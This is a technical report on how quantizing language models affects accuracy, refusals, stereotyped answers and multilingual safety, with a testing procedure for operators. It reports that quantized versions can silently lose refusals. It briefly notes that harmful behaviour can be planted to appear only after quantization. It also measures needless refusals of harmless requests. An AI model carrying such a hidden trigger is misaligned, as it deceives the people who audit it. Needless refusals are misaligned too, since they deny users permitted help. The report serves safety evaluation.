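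Much larger models lose less at 4 bits. The cleanest test is in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares a 16-bit open model of 501 billion parameters with FP8 and NVFP4 versions made from it without retraining. Across 22 benchmarks, FP8 averaged 0.03 points above the original and NVFP4 averaged 0.45 below it. Reflection warns that single scores can shift by a point or two between runs. Even so, the NVFP4 version scored lower on 16 of the 20 benchmarks where the scores differed, which chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time if the benchmarks were independent. The loss is probably real, but it is tiny compared with the saving in compute. At 50 tokens a second per user, the NVFP4 version on four chips produced six times as many tokens per chip as the 16-bit version on eight.

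Reflection also measured fidelity on 64 transcripts of agents at work, each 32,768 tokens long. The released NVFP4 version had an average KL divergence of 0.029 from the baseline, slightly less than in the 90-to-80 example above. The two versions ranked the same token first at 96.8% of positions, so their top-ranked tokens differed about once every 31 tokens, or roughly a thousand times in each transcript. Most of these differences must be harmless, or the benchmark scores would have fallen much further.

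The fidelity figures were more useful than benchmarks for choosing between recipes. Plain rounding gave a divergence of 0.0315, higher than the released recipe's, and this ranking held across nearly all the transcripts. The benchmark results had no clear pattern, with plain rounding beating the released recipe by 0.5 points on AIME and 0.7 on GPQA Diamond but losing on several others. Quantizing one further group of layers was not justified, because it would have made the model 0.5% smaller but raised the divergence to 0.0308, cancelling most of the gain from the better recipe.

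*Replay the Curvature* (Ding, Li et al., 2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3.5-397B with weights and activations in NVFP4. The 16-bit model answered 12,047 of 15,461 questions correctly, and the version converted with the paper's own method answered 11,968, a retained score of 99.35%. The eight other methods tested, also in NVFP4, retained between 93.86% and 98.38%. The worst of them lowered the GPQA Diamond score from 55% to 43%. So a 4-bit version of this model can be nearly lossless, but an operator can't assume that a particular version is just because it uses NVFP4.

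Ding and colleagues ran a paired test on their 4-bit version of the model and the runner-up, which was also 4-bit. Theirs alone was right on 902 questions and the runner-up alone on 786, a difference that chance would produce about 0.5% of the time. Their version was only 0.75 points more accurate, although one version was right and the other wrong on 11% of the questions. It answered 79 fewer questions correctly than the 16-bit model. If those two also differed on about 11% of the questions, that loss is about two standard errors, so it is probably real too, though very small.

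Nvidia (2026) published scores for an NVFP4 version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro that look better still:

| Benchmark | Baseline (labelled FP8) | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 88.51 | 88.42 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 68.67 | 69.33 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom (customer service) | 96.49 | 98.25 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 53.45 | 53.75 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 76.53 | 75.68 |
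| Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line work) | 51.39 | 50.69 |

The largest gap, on the customer-service test, is two tasks out of 114, and four of the six results are from single runs. As with Kimi K3, the baseline experts' weights were already in 4-bit form, and Nvidia (2026) confirms that the conversion leaves those bits unchanged in its notes on the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table therefore mainly shows the effect of rounding the experts' activations to 4 bits.

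Conversions have also improved. In Singh's records, community-made versions of models from 2023 changed 13.7% of results and moved the score by a median of 2.6 points. For one vendor's later versions of Llama 3.1, the figures were 4.8% and 0.9 points. Together, these results make a good case for 4 bits as the default for a very large model doing ordinary work, provided the operator picks a carefully made conversion.

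### Small models and 3 bits

The case weakens quickly as models shrink. Zhou and colleagues compared 76 quantized configurations from five model families, using four methods and 11 benchmarks. They quantized only the weights, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters. These are the retention figures, in percent, for the Qwen3 models after GPTQ:

| Parameters | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
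|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 100.7 | 70.8 | 30.6 | 6.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 100.8 | 80.7 | 44.2 | 3.6 |
| 4 billion | 100.1 | 95.4 | 72.4 | 2.5 |
| 8 billion | 100.2 | 95.9 | 81.2 | 2.2 |
| 14 billion | 100.1 | 98.1 | 87.9 | 8.4 |

At 8 bits, a model's size doesn't affect how much accuracy it loses, and at 2 bits every model's performance collapses. In between, a model small enough to run on a phone can lose almost a third of its ability at a precision where the largest model loses 2%.

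The choice of quantization method matters most at 3 bits, where retention ranged from 37.9% to 94.5% across the models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Going from 4 bits to 3 lowered retention by a median of 43.7 points with rounding to nearest, 12.7 with GPTQ, 10.8 with AWQ and 5.9 with SpQR. SpQR keeps a few sensitive weights at higher precision, so it uses somewhat more than its nominal 3 bits. A good result at 4 bits doesn't predict a good one at 3. On Llama-2-7B, rounding to nearest had the highest retention of the four methods at 4 bits (95.1%) and the lowest at 3 bits (60.0%).

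An average over tasks can hide much of the accuracy loss. At 3 bits, the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters kept 70% of its score on commonsense questions, 39% on factual knowledge and 24% on reasoning. An operator who tested it only on commonsense questions would badly underestimate the loss on the other tasks.

Zhou and colleagues traced the effect of size to the way errors pass through the model. Each layer adds some new error and also amplifies or dampens the error it receives:

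error after a layer ≈ gain × error before it + new error

If each of 40 layers multiplies the error it receives by 1.05 and adds one unit of its own, the total reaches about 121 units. With a multiplier of 0.95, it reaches only about 17. These multipliers are invented, but the pattern matches what the team measured in Qwen3 models. Errors kept growing in the middle layers of the small models but mostly held steady or shrank a little in those of the larger models, which also tended to add less error at each layer. The same rounded weights did more harm on mathematics problems than on ordinary text because the rounding errors happened to line up more closely with the activations that mathematics problems produce.

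### Long answers and long documents

Many of these benchmarks are multiple choice, so the model answers with one letter. It is right as long as the correct option remains the most probable, and a small error in the probabilities can't affect later steps because there are none. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens has many more chances to make a mistake. If rounding gives each token a 1 in 100,000 chance of a mistake that makes the answer wrong, a 10-token answer fails 0.01% of the time and a 10,000-token answer fails 9.5% of the time. Real models catch some of their own mistakes, so this exaggerates the effect, but it shows why short tests can miss it.

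Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ReSET*, quantized the weights and activations of five reasoning models to NVFP4 with plain rounding and gave them 120 AIME problems, averaging over eight runs:

| Model | 16-bit baseline | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.7 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.4 | 62.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.4 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.1 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.8 | 74.4 |

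The models' average score on AIME fell from 65.1% to 59.9%. The same models lost an average of 3.0 points on GPQA Diamond and 2.1 on a programming test. Nvidia's 49-billion-parameter model likewise lost more on AIME than on GPQA Diamond before distillation.

Lee and colleagues also found how some of the solutions went wrong. In one, the quantized model still ranked the correct next word, "three", first, but it gave "four" enough probability that random sampling occasionally picked it. The wrong number then carried through the rest of the working. Top-1 agreement would miss this shift because the top-ranked word was unchanged, but KL divergence detects it. The team made sampling less random at tokens such as digits and operators, and more random where several continuations were plausible. This raised the AIME average to 62.5%, recovering roughly half of the loss without changing any weights.

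Quantized models can also write more. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) covers 28 combinations of model and quantization method, and those that lost the most accuracy also tended to lengthen their reasoning most (a correlation of −0.73 between the change in accuracy and the change in length). The effect was strongest in small models and on hard problems. The extra tokens reduce the savings from quantization. A version that runs twice as fast per token but writes 50% more tokens takes only 25% less time to finish. Large models can run on too. Asked to estimate the cost of 893 school uniforms at 88 yuan each, one of the 4-bit versions of Qwen3.5-397B that Ding and colleagues tested worked out the right answer, 80,000, and then repeated "Wait, I'll write 80000" until it hit the output limit. Two other 4-bit versions of the same model gave the answer without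 the repetition.

Lower precision can also reduce accuracy on long inputs. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) found that the loss in finding information grew with the length of the text, with 4-bit versions losing up to 23% on average at 128,000 tokens. The drop was up to five times as large in some other languages as in English. Long inputs are probably harder because the model has to pick one passage out of thousands of similar ones, and small errors make them harder to tell apart. Newer and larger models may lose less. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost nothing on long documents in Nvidia's table, though its baseline already had 4-bit experts. In the NVFP4 version of Beam, Reflection kept the attention layers, which look up information in the text, at 16 bits. An operator whose users upload whole contracts or code repositories should test at that length and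 in the languages those users write in.

### Careless conversion

Some of the worst results come from the conversion to lower precision or the software around it. When Kübler and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B, its score fell from 57.2% to 17.7%. They then spot-checked the same file in a different serving program and found a much smaller drop, which suggested that a bug in the first program, rather than the 4-bit weights, caused most of the loss.

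Rounding every part of a model in the same way can be just as destructive. Some models keep a fixed-size memory, the recurrent state, which they update with every token instead of storing a cache entry for each one. An error in that state can affect all later tokens. *STEPQuant* (2026) reports that a Kimi model with its recurrent state cut uniformly to 4 bits wrote an average of 63,400 tokens per AIME problem, close to the limit of 65,536, and solved almost none of the problems. With a method that accounted for when and where errors matter, answers stayed close to their normal length and accuracy held up. Average output length is therefore an early warning that an operator can check before grading any answers.

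Rounding weights closer to their original values doesn't always make a model better. Ding and colleagues tried a variant of GPTQ that processes the columns of weights in a different order. It brought the weights of Qwen3.5-397B closer to the originals but lowered the retained score from 98.8% to 96.3%. Singh compared GPTQ with AWQ in eight pairings of model and benchmark, and in five of them, using a different random sample of calibration text could change which method scored higher.

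The grading method can change a score far more than quantization does. Singh took a 16-bit model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and changed only the rule that extracts the final number from the text. The score went from 23% to 57%.

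## Testing refusals and other safety behaviour after quantization

To test refusals, an operator sends the same harmful requests to the 16-bit baseline and to the quantized version. A judge, usually another language model, labels each answer as a refusal or as compliance. Publishers of quantized models often leave this test out. Nvidia's comparison for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, used six benchmarks, none of which measures refusals. Operators who rely on such a comparison assume that if quantization hasn't hurt the quality of a model's answers, it hasn't weakened its refusals either.

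### Lost refusals behind steady quality scores

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, checked this assumption on 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Eleven combinations were INT4 conversions by AWQ or GPTQ. The rest were in GGUF, a file format that many people use to run models on their own computers. The digit in a GGUF label such as Q4_K_M gives the nominal number of bits.

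Each version answered about 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. The main quality scores, BERTScore and ROUGE-L, compare a model's answer with a reference text. The paper applies the term "hidden danger" to a version whose quality fell by no more than 2 points, or rose, while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine versions met this definition:

| Model | Version | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
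|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the nine are among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. The GGUF versions did much better at similar precision. By an AI judge's labels, the refusal rate changed by at most 2.8 points in each of the 22 GGUF versions with a nominal 4 to 8 bits. For each of the 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others, so an operator could not have relied on a general relationship between quality and safety to correct for the problem.

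There are good reasons not to generalise from these numbers. All the models are small, and small models also lose the most at 4 bits in ordinary tests. Similarity to a reference text is a weak measure of quality, because a model can get the facts wrong while using similar wording. Kadadekar also ran exam questions but did not use them to classify the versions. The 8-point gains in BERTScore are also odd, because rounding weights doesn't normally improve a model. The GGUF versions ran in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ versions in others, so the software may explain some of the difference. One author made all 11 conversions, and a flaw in that process could have affected several of them.

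The labels are less of a worry. A second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9%, and no version changed category. But no human checked either judge, and the size of the loss depends on the measure. By the first judge's labels, the largest losses were 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ, and no Q3_K_S version changed by more than 8.2 points, which is below the paper's threshold. The results show that a small model can lose most of its refusals without a drop in similarity scores, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens.

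### How often other studies find a loss

Other studies mostly agree that 8-bit quantization is safe for refusals, but they disagree about 4-bit. The largest, Prasad and Pal's *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (2026), found little harm at either precision. It collected about 322,000 responses from nine models at 16 bits, GPTQ INT8 and AWQ INT4. At INT4, the share of harmful requests that succeeded stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model at 16 bits, where the share rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

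Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, likewise found almost no change in six models with up to 9 billion parameters. They quantized the models with NF4, a 4-bit format whose values are closer together near zero, and tested each model on 313 harmful requests. Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 4.8% of the requests at both 16 and 4 bits, and Qwen3-8B to 6.7% at 16 bits and 5.4% at 4 bits.

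A test of the same Qwen3-4B with other prompts and another 4-bit method went less well. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, gave it 300 prompts from each of four sets, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge. Their plain INT4 version rounds weights without the adjustments that AWQ makes. The scores are percentages:

| Behaviour | 16-bit baseline | INT8 | AWQ (4-bit) | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
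| Follows explicit instructions | 83.33 | 80.33 | 77.67 | 82.33 |
| Handles ordinary user requests | 66.00 | 62.67 | 62.33 | 57.67 |
| Complies with deceptive requests | 42.67 | 47.00 | 45.33 | 53.67 |
| Complies with harmful requests | 14.67 | 13.33 | 11.00 | 19.00 |

At INT4, the model complied with 33 more deceptive requests. Two separate samples of 300 would differ by that much less than 1% of the time if both versions were equally willing to comply. But the table makes 12 comparisons with the baseline, so one such result is only suggestive. Harmful compliance rose from 14.67% to 19.00%, a difference of 13 requests, and chance would produce a gap that large about 16% of the time. A paired test on the individual answers might show that the rise was more than chance, but the percentages aren't enough to show it. The share of ordinary requests the model handled also fell by 8 percentage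 points at INT4. An operator who tested on real user traffic could have noticed that drop, but would have missed it by testing only explicit instructions.

At INT4, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's measured compliance with harmful requests rose from 56.67% to 77.56%, but the share of its answers full of repeated phrases also rose, from 3% to 42%. Asked for the meanest possible insult, the model produced a loop of sentences about "insinuating". A judge may count such useless output as compliance because it contains no refusal, so the rise in measured compliance is a poor measure of how much more dangerous the model became. The model's score on a programming test also fell from 41% to 9%, so a quality check would have rejected it.

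Results for medical models are similar. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 450 harmful medical requests each. Refusal rates hardly changed at INT8. At INT4, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 37.3% to 30.7%, while its scores on two tests of medical knowledge fell by only 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly more often at INT4. The researchers identified refusals by keyword search, so changes in phrasing may explain part of either result. Refusal rates differed much more between models than between precisions, ranging from 10% to 75% at 16 bits.

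The paper also reports that Qwen2.5-7B lost 27% of its score on medical emergencies at INT4. That figure comes from 19 conversations, which the model graded itself. It is a reason to test responses to emergencies properly, but not evidence that quantization makes them worse.

Some of the disagreement about 4 bits may come from randomness in the answers. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B changed its decision to refuse or comply on 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 23.6% at temperature 1. Prasad and Pal also found that a higher temperature made decisions much less stable, even where average compliance barely changed. The combined effect of quantization and a high temperature was mostly no larger than the sum of their separate effects, although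 Prasad and Pal had expected that each might make the other worse. An operator who asks each question only once can mistake this instability for an effect of quantization.

### Stereotypes and other languages

Bias tests show a clearer relation to the number of bits. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, used 12,148 questions that can't be answered from the text. Such a question might describe an older and a younger job applicant and ask which one is bad with computers. The right answer is "unknown". The researchers asked each question five times at each of five precisions, picked out those on which the 16-bit model never chose the stereotype, and counted how many drew it at least once from the quantized versions. The results, in percent:

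| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 17.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 21.1 |

This way of counting somewhat exaggerates the effect, because questions with no stereotyped answers in five tries can only get worse, and some would if the same model answered again. The 8-bit column suggests that such noise accounts for less than 1%. Averaged across the three models, the share of stereotyped answers also rose, from 17.5% at 16 bits to 24.2% at 3 bits, while the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%.

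Whether ordinary tests would have caught this depends on the model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. At 3 bits it rose by 83% for Phi-3.5-mini, which no operator would overlook, but by only 10% for Mistral-7B. At 4 bits the increases were between 2.8% and 10.5%.

*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds moderate changes at 4 bits and larger ones at 3. In one of its tests, quantization weakened the models' preference for stereotyped sentences, but only by making them less certain about every kind of sentence, so a lower bias score can be a sign that quantization has damaged the model.

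Newer and larger models seem to keep their safety behaviour better, at least down to 4 bits. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, asked Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B to continue articles that opened with a stereotype. At 16 bits, Qwen challenged or declined the stereotype in 86% of its answers and Gemma in 63%. These shares changed by less than 5 percentage points down to 4.0 bits per weight, but fell by 25 to 54 points at 2.8 bits and below. The two most compressed Qwen versions mostly failed by repeating the opening they had been given. Gemma at 2.2 bits still continued the articles, and the share of its answers that the main judge labelled as endorsing the stereotype rose by 17 points.

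Ferrara measured the bits in each file and found that the "3-bit" versions stored 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight. Files with the same label can also differ. The "2-bit" versions of Gemma and Qwen stored 2.2 and 2.8 bits per weight. Such differences may explain some of the contradictions between studies. The standard checks also missed the main change, which was the stereotypes that appeared in open-ended writing. Neither refusal tests nor multiple-choice tests include such writing, and Gemma's scores on the refusal tests fell by only 3 to 6 points at 2.2 bits.

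Users who write in other languages may lose more protection than English speakers. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, sent the same harmful requests in three languages to three models. These are the shares of safe answers, in percent, for two of them:

| Model and version | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
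| Qwen-2.5-7B, 16-bit | 87.1 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GPTQ (4-bit) | 87.0 | 74.5 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16-bit | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ (4-bit) | 78.7 | 6.9 | 15.3 |

Testing the 4-bit Qwen model only in English would have shown no loss of safety. FP8 and an 8-bit integer method stayed within 4 points of the baseline in every language. Llama's safety in Korean and Arabic was already poor before quantization, so users of those languages would benefit more from a different model than from a different format.

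### Why refusals change

One explanation is that quantization shifts every probability a little, which changes only close decisions. Suppose a model has a 55% chance of refusing a request and a 45% chance of answering it. If quantization moves 6 points from refusing to answering, the model will answer at temperature 0. The same shift wouldn't change the outcome for a request the model refuses with 99% probability.

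*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) supports this with data on two models that answer decision questions. In one of them, the original was less than 70% sure of its answer on 16% of the test questions. Those questions accounted for 98% of the decisions that changed in FP8 and 86% of those that changed in NVFP4. Where the original was at least 90% sure, NVFP4 changed only 11 of 18,125 decisions. These tests did not measure refusals, but the same reasoning should apply to them. It would also explain why a model with weak refusals, such as SmolLM3-3B, loses more of them.

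However, the size of the shift doesn't determine its direction. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) describes a model that picked up a preference indirectly from its training data. At 8 bits the preference stayed about the same. One 4-bit method strengthened it and another weakened it, although their rounding errors were similar in size. Preferences that the researchers trained openly were about five times less sensitive to the choice of method. So if one 4-bit version keeps its refusals, that is only weak evidence that a version made by a different method will keep them too.

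A second explanation is that rounding damages the parts of a model that recognise harm, but this damage doesn't explain why only some versions lose their refusals. Kadadekar looked for neurons (single units within a layer) whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless requests. Quantization caused 1.39 times as much error in these neurons as in the others, and the ratio was about the same in versions that kept their refusals as in versions that lost them.

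Researchers can also look for a refusal direction, a pattern of activity that separates requests a model refuses from those it answers. To compare the direction before and after quantization, they use cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two lists of numbers a and b:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A value of 1 means the directions are identical. In Kadadekar's tests, the similarity stayed above 0.97, an angle of at most 14 degrees, in every quantized version, including the one whose refusal rate fell by 68 points. Refusals may have fallen because harmful requests produced less activity along that direction, or because later layers responded to it less, but the measurement can't distinguish between these possibilities.

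Prosvirnin and colleagues found something similar when they looked at which words a model was closest to producing just before it answered. In most of their models at 4 bits, words about danger still separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. Words of compliance became relatively more common on harmful requests in the three standard Qwen3 models, yet those models gave no more harmful answers than before quantization. In the other study, refusals collapsed even though the internal signal held, so neither kind of measurement can replace reading the answers.

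### Lost refusals from a compressed KV cache

Quantizing only the key-value (KV) cache can also make a model lose refusals. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) kept the weights of 11 models at 16 bits and rounded only the cache. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, meaning that it complied with that share of the requests it had originally refused, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8% at 4 bits. Gemma-2-9B was safe at 3 bits but lost 92% of its refusals at 2 bits.

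Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90% at 4 bits, but its quality had already visibly collapsed at 6 bits. Its perplexity there was about 1,800 times the normal value, and the share of instructions it followed strictly had dropped from 69.5% to 16.8%. Mistral is the better example of a hidden loss, although its loss was compared only with perplexity, and a broader set of quality tests might have shown a problem.

Outliers explain much of the difference between models. The cache stores values in many channels, one for each component of the stored results. Suppose one channel ranges from −60 to 60 and another, which matters for refusals, ranges from −1 to 1. If both share a single 4-bit scale, its 15 steps cover a range of 120, so each step is 8 wide. Every value in the small channel then rounds to the same number, which erases the channel's information. If the small channel has its own scale, its steps are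 only 0.13 wide.

To test for this, Xu and colleagues found the layer whose rounding destroyed the most refusals and rounded it twice, once with a single scale and once with a scale for each channel:

share of damage avoided = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales / refusals lost with one scale)

In Mistral-7B, quantizing the worst layer with one scale removed 34.2% of refusals. Separate scales avoided 77% of that damage, reducing the loss to about 8%. A high share of damage avoided means that outliers were making the single scale too coarse for smaller channels, so finer scales should help. They help less if the damage is spread over many layers, even when the share is high. When the share is low, the refusals probably depend on the outlier channels themselves, and keeping the worst layers at 16 bits is the safer repair. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, a conference version of this work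 by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, reports that where a model's refusals are located depends on how its developer trained it after the initial training, not on its architecture.

The repairs need no retraining. These are the percentages of refusals lost before and after them:

| Model | Bits in cache | Repair | Lost before | Lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | first two layers at 16 bits | 90.3 | 1.9 |
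| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | one scale per 64 channels | 91.8 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | one scale per 64 channels | 51.6 | 7.6 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | one scale per 64 channels | 19.9 | 5.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | one scale per 64 channels | 15.2 | 7.3 |

The two best repairs recovered 97 to 98% of the lost refusals, and the weakest in the table recovered about half. In these five models, the repairs made the cache 3 to 7% larger than using the lower precision throughout. Diagnosing a model took about 35 minutes of chip time, but the diagnosis is not fully reliable. In a separate check on Llama-3.1-8B, finer scales increased the losses by 46%, and in Qwen-2.5-7B, protecting four layers worked worse than protecting two. An operator should therefore try several settings and test refusals after each.

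Most of these experiments simulated the rounding, and few services would run a 2-bit cache. But Xu and colleagues also ran Qwen-2.5-7B with an FP8 cache in vLLM, a widely used serving program. The model lost 7.1% of its refusals with the common E4M3 format and 30.3% with E5M2, which stores one fewer significant bit. Qwen-2.5-7B is unusually fragile, so other models should lose less. Still, many operators use an FP8 cache without much thought, so refusals should be tested separately with it.

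Repairing the weights is more expensive. Al Hakim and colleagues scored each weight by its effect on fairness and safety relative to its effect on general ability, then kept the top 60% at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4. In Llama-3.1-8B, safe answers in Arabic rose from 24.7% with ordinary AWQ to 89.1%. The 16-bit model managed only 31.9%, so the method did more than restore what rounding had removed. It also gives up most of the saving:

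0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight

An 8-bit version would be smaller, and it stayed close to the baseline in the same tests. Protecting only 20% of the weights lowers the average to 6.4 bits. That version of Llama gave fewer harmful answers than the 16-bit model on the two English tests reported for it, but scored 2.7 points lower on a multiple-choice safety exam.

### A test procedure

None of these studies tests refusals in a quantized model of frontier size. The largest model tested has 72 billion parameters, and only its cache was at low precision. The largest with quantized weights has 31 billion. Bigger models lose less accuracy at 4 bits, and their refusals may well weaken less too, but that is an extrapolation, so anyone who serves such a model needs to test its refusals directly.

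The test must use the file that customers will get, in the same serving program and with the same cache format, system prompt and temperature. Testing the original model is not enough, because someone can plant harmful behaviour that appears only after quantization, as research cited by Kadadekar has shown. The operator should compare at least these behaviours:

| Behaviour | Where to find prompts | What counts as a loss |
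|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | AdvBench, HarmBench, StrongREJECT, SORRY-Bench | usable harmful content in place of a refusal |
| Answering harmless requests that sound alarming | FalseReject, XSTest | a new refusal |
| Withholding judgement about groups of people | BBQ, QuantiBias | a stereotype in place of "unknown" or a correction |
| Declining to deceive | DeceptionBench | help with the deception |
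| Taking care with tools | the operator's own cases | an action without the confirmation the baseline asked for |

The last row will take operators the most work, because none of the studies above tested an agent's actions. An operator can collect cases in which the baseline stopped to ask before it deleted a file or sent a payment, and replay them on the quantized model. The harmful and harmless requests should also be in every language that many customers use.

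Easy prompts don't help much in comparing a model with its quantized version, because quantization mostly changes decisions that were already close. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models refuse only 0.4 to 2.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, but 15 to 45% of those in the newer FalseReject. FalseReject therefore leaves far more room to see a change.

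**Number of prompts.** The paired test described earlier also works for refusals. The number of prompts depends on the share of decisions that change and on the largest loss the operator will accept, the margin. Singh's planning figure of 1,855 questions corresponds to this rule:

prompts ≈ 6.2 × share of decisions that change / margin²

If 5% of decisions change and the margin is 2 points, the operator needs about 775 harmful requests. With 300, the 90% confidence interval would extend 2.1 points either side of the result, so the test could not show equivalence within 2 points even if the versions were equally safe. For a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests, a 2-point margin is too wide, because a 2-point drop in refusals would triple the number of harmful answers. With a margin of 1 point and 2% of decisions changing, the operator needs 1,240 requests. The four sets in the first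 row of the table contain about 1,600 in total, though some may overlap.

If the service runs at a temperature above zero, the model should answer each prompt about five times. These answers count as one prompt in the statistics because they are not independent. Running the baseline twice shows how many decisions change without quantization.

A keyword search is not good enough for counting refusals. In the *Door-in-the-Face* tests, searching for refusal phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while a judge's reading of the responses gave 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, the search gave 7.0% and the judge 11.5%. A language model with a written rubric is more reliable than a keyword search, provided that the same judge labels responses from both the original and quantized models without knowing which is which.

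The rubric should include a label for incoherent text. In tests by Al Hakim and colleagues, one 8-bit method made Gemma-7B write nonsense, which two automatic classifiers scored as 100% harmful. People should also check a sample of perhaps 200 labels, weighted towards answers where the two versions differ. In Ferrara's comparison with a human reader, the main automatic judge closely matched the human on endorsements of stereotypes (14.1% against 14.8%) but found far too many rebuttals (76% against 47%).

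Many services also run a separate filter that blocks requests before the model answers. On one set of harmless requests, the filter accounted for 74% of Opus 5's apparent refusals. An operator should first test the model with the filter off, because the filter may hide a loss in the model's own safety behaviour, and then test the whole service with the filter on.

**Thresholds.** For harmful requests, a reasonable margin, fixed in advance, is 1 point if the baseline refuses nearly everything and 2 points if it doesn't. For needless refusals and bias, 3 points is a workable margin, which Ferrara also uses. The quantized version passes if the whole 90% interval for its loss lies below the margin and fails if the whole interval lies above it. If the interval includes the margin, the test needs more prompts. For the most dangerous requests, such as help with weapons that could kill many people,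 an average is the wrong standard, and a person should read every answer the quantized version gives to a request that the baseline refused. Even if there are no failures in 300 independent prompts, the true failure rate could still be up to about 1%.

If a version fails, the operator should first rule out incoherent output and faults in the serving software. The operator should then try the cache at 16 bits, another 4-bit recipe and finally 8 bits, repeating the full test each time.

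## Limiting how long a model reasons

An operator can also save compute by having a model reason less before it answers, without changing its numerical precision. The model runs once for every token of reasoning, so fewer tokens take less compute. Reasoning less can also reduce accuracy, because a language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token, however hard the question is. If it has to give the product of 17 and 24 immediately, it must do all the work in one pass. If it first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, it only has to add the two results. Longer reasoning also gives the model a chance to notice a mistake and try another approach.

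### How operators set the amount

The simplest control is a fixed token budget. The serving software counts the reasoning tokens and interrupts the model at the limit, and the model then answers from what it has worked out so far. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can be run this way. The budget caps the compute used for reasoning, but it may stop the model just before it reaches the solution.

An effort level is a softer control. The user picks a word such as low, medium or high, and the model has learned in training to write more or less accordingly. The training differs between developers, as Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, describe. OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Moonshot penalised Kimi K3 for exceeding a token budget on each problem. Thinking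 Machines Lab trained its Inkling model with an effort value and a cost for each token. In simplified form, training with a token cost maximises

reward = score for the answer − cost per token × number of tokens

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and another 1,000 tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer by 2 percentage points, adding 0.02 to the expected reward. The model learns to write those tokens if the penalty is 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, and to stop before them if it is 0.05. This kind of training balances accuracy against length on average, so it doesn't guarantee that a higher reasoning level does better on every question. The "medium" level also doesn't mean the same amount of reasoning in different models.

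With adaptive thinking, the model also chooses whether to reason at all. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the effort level in current Claude models as only soft guidance on how often and how deeply the model thinks. A separate setting puts a hard cap on the combined length of the reasoning and the reply. An operator who sets that cap too low to save money may pay for the reasoning and get a reply that is cut off.

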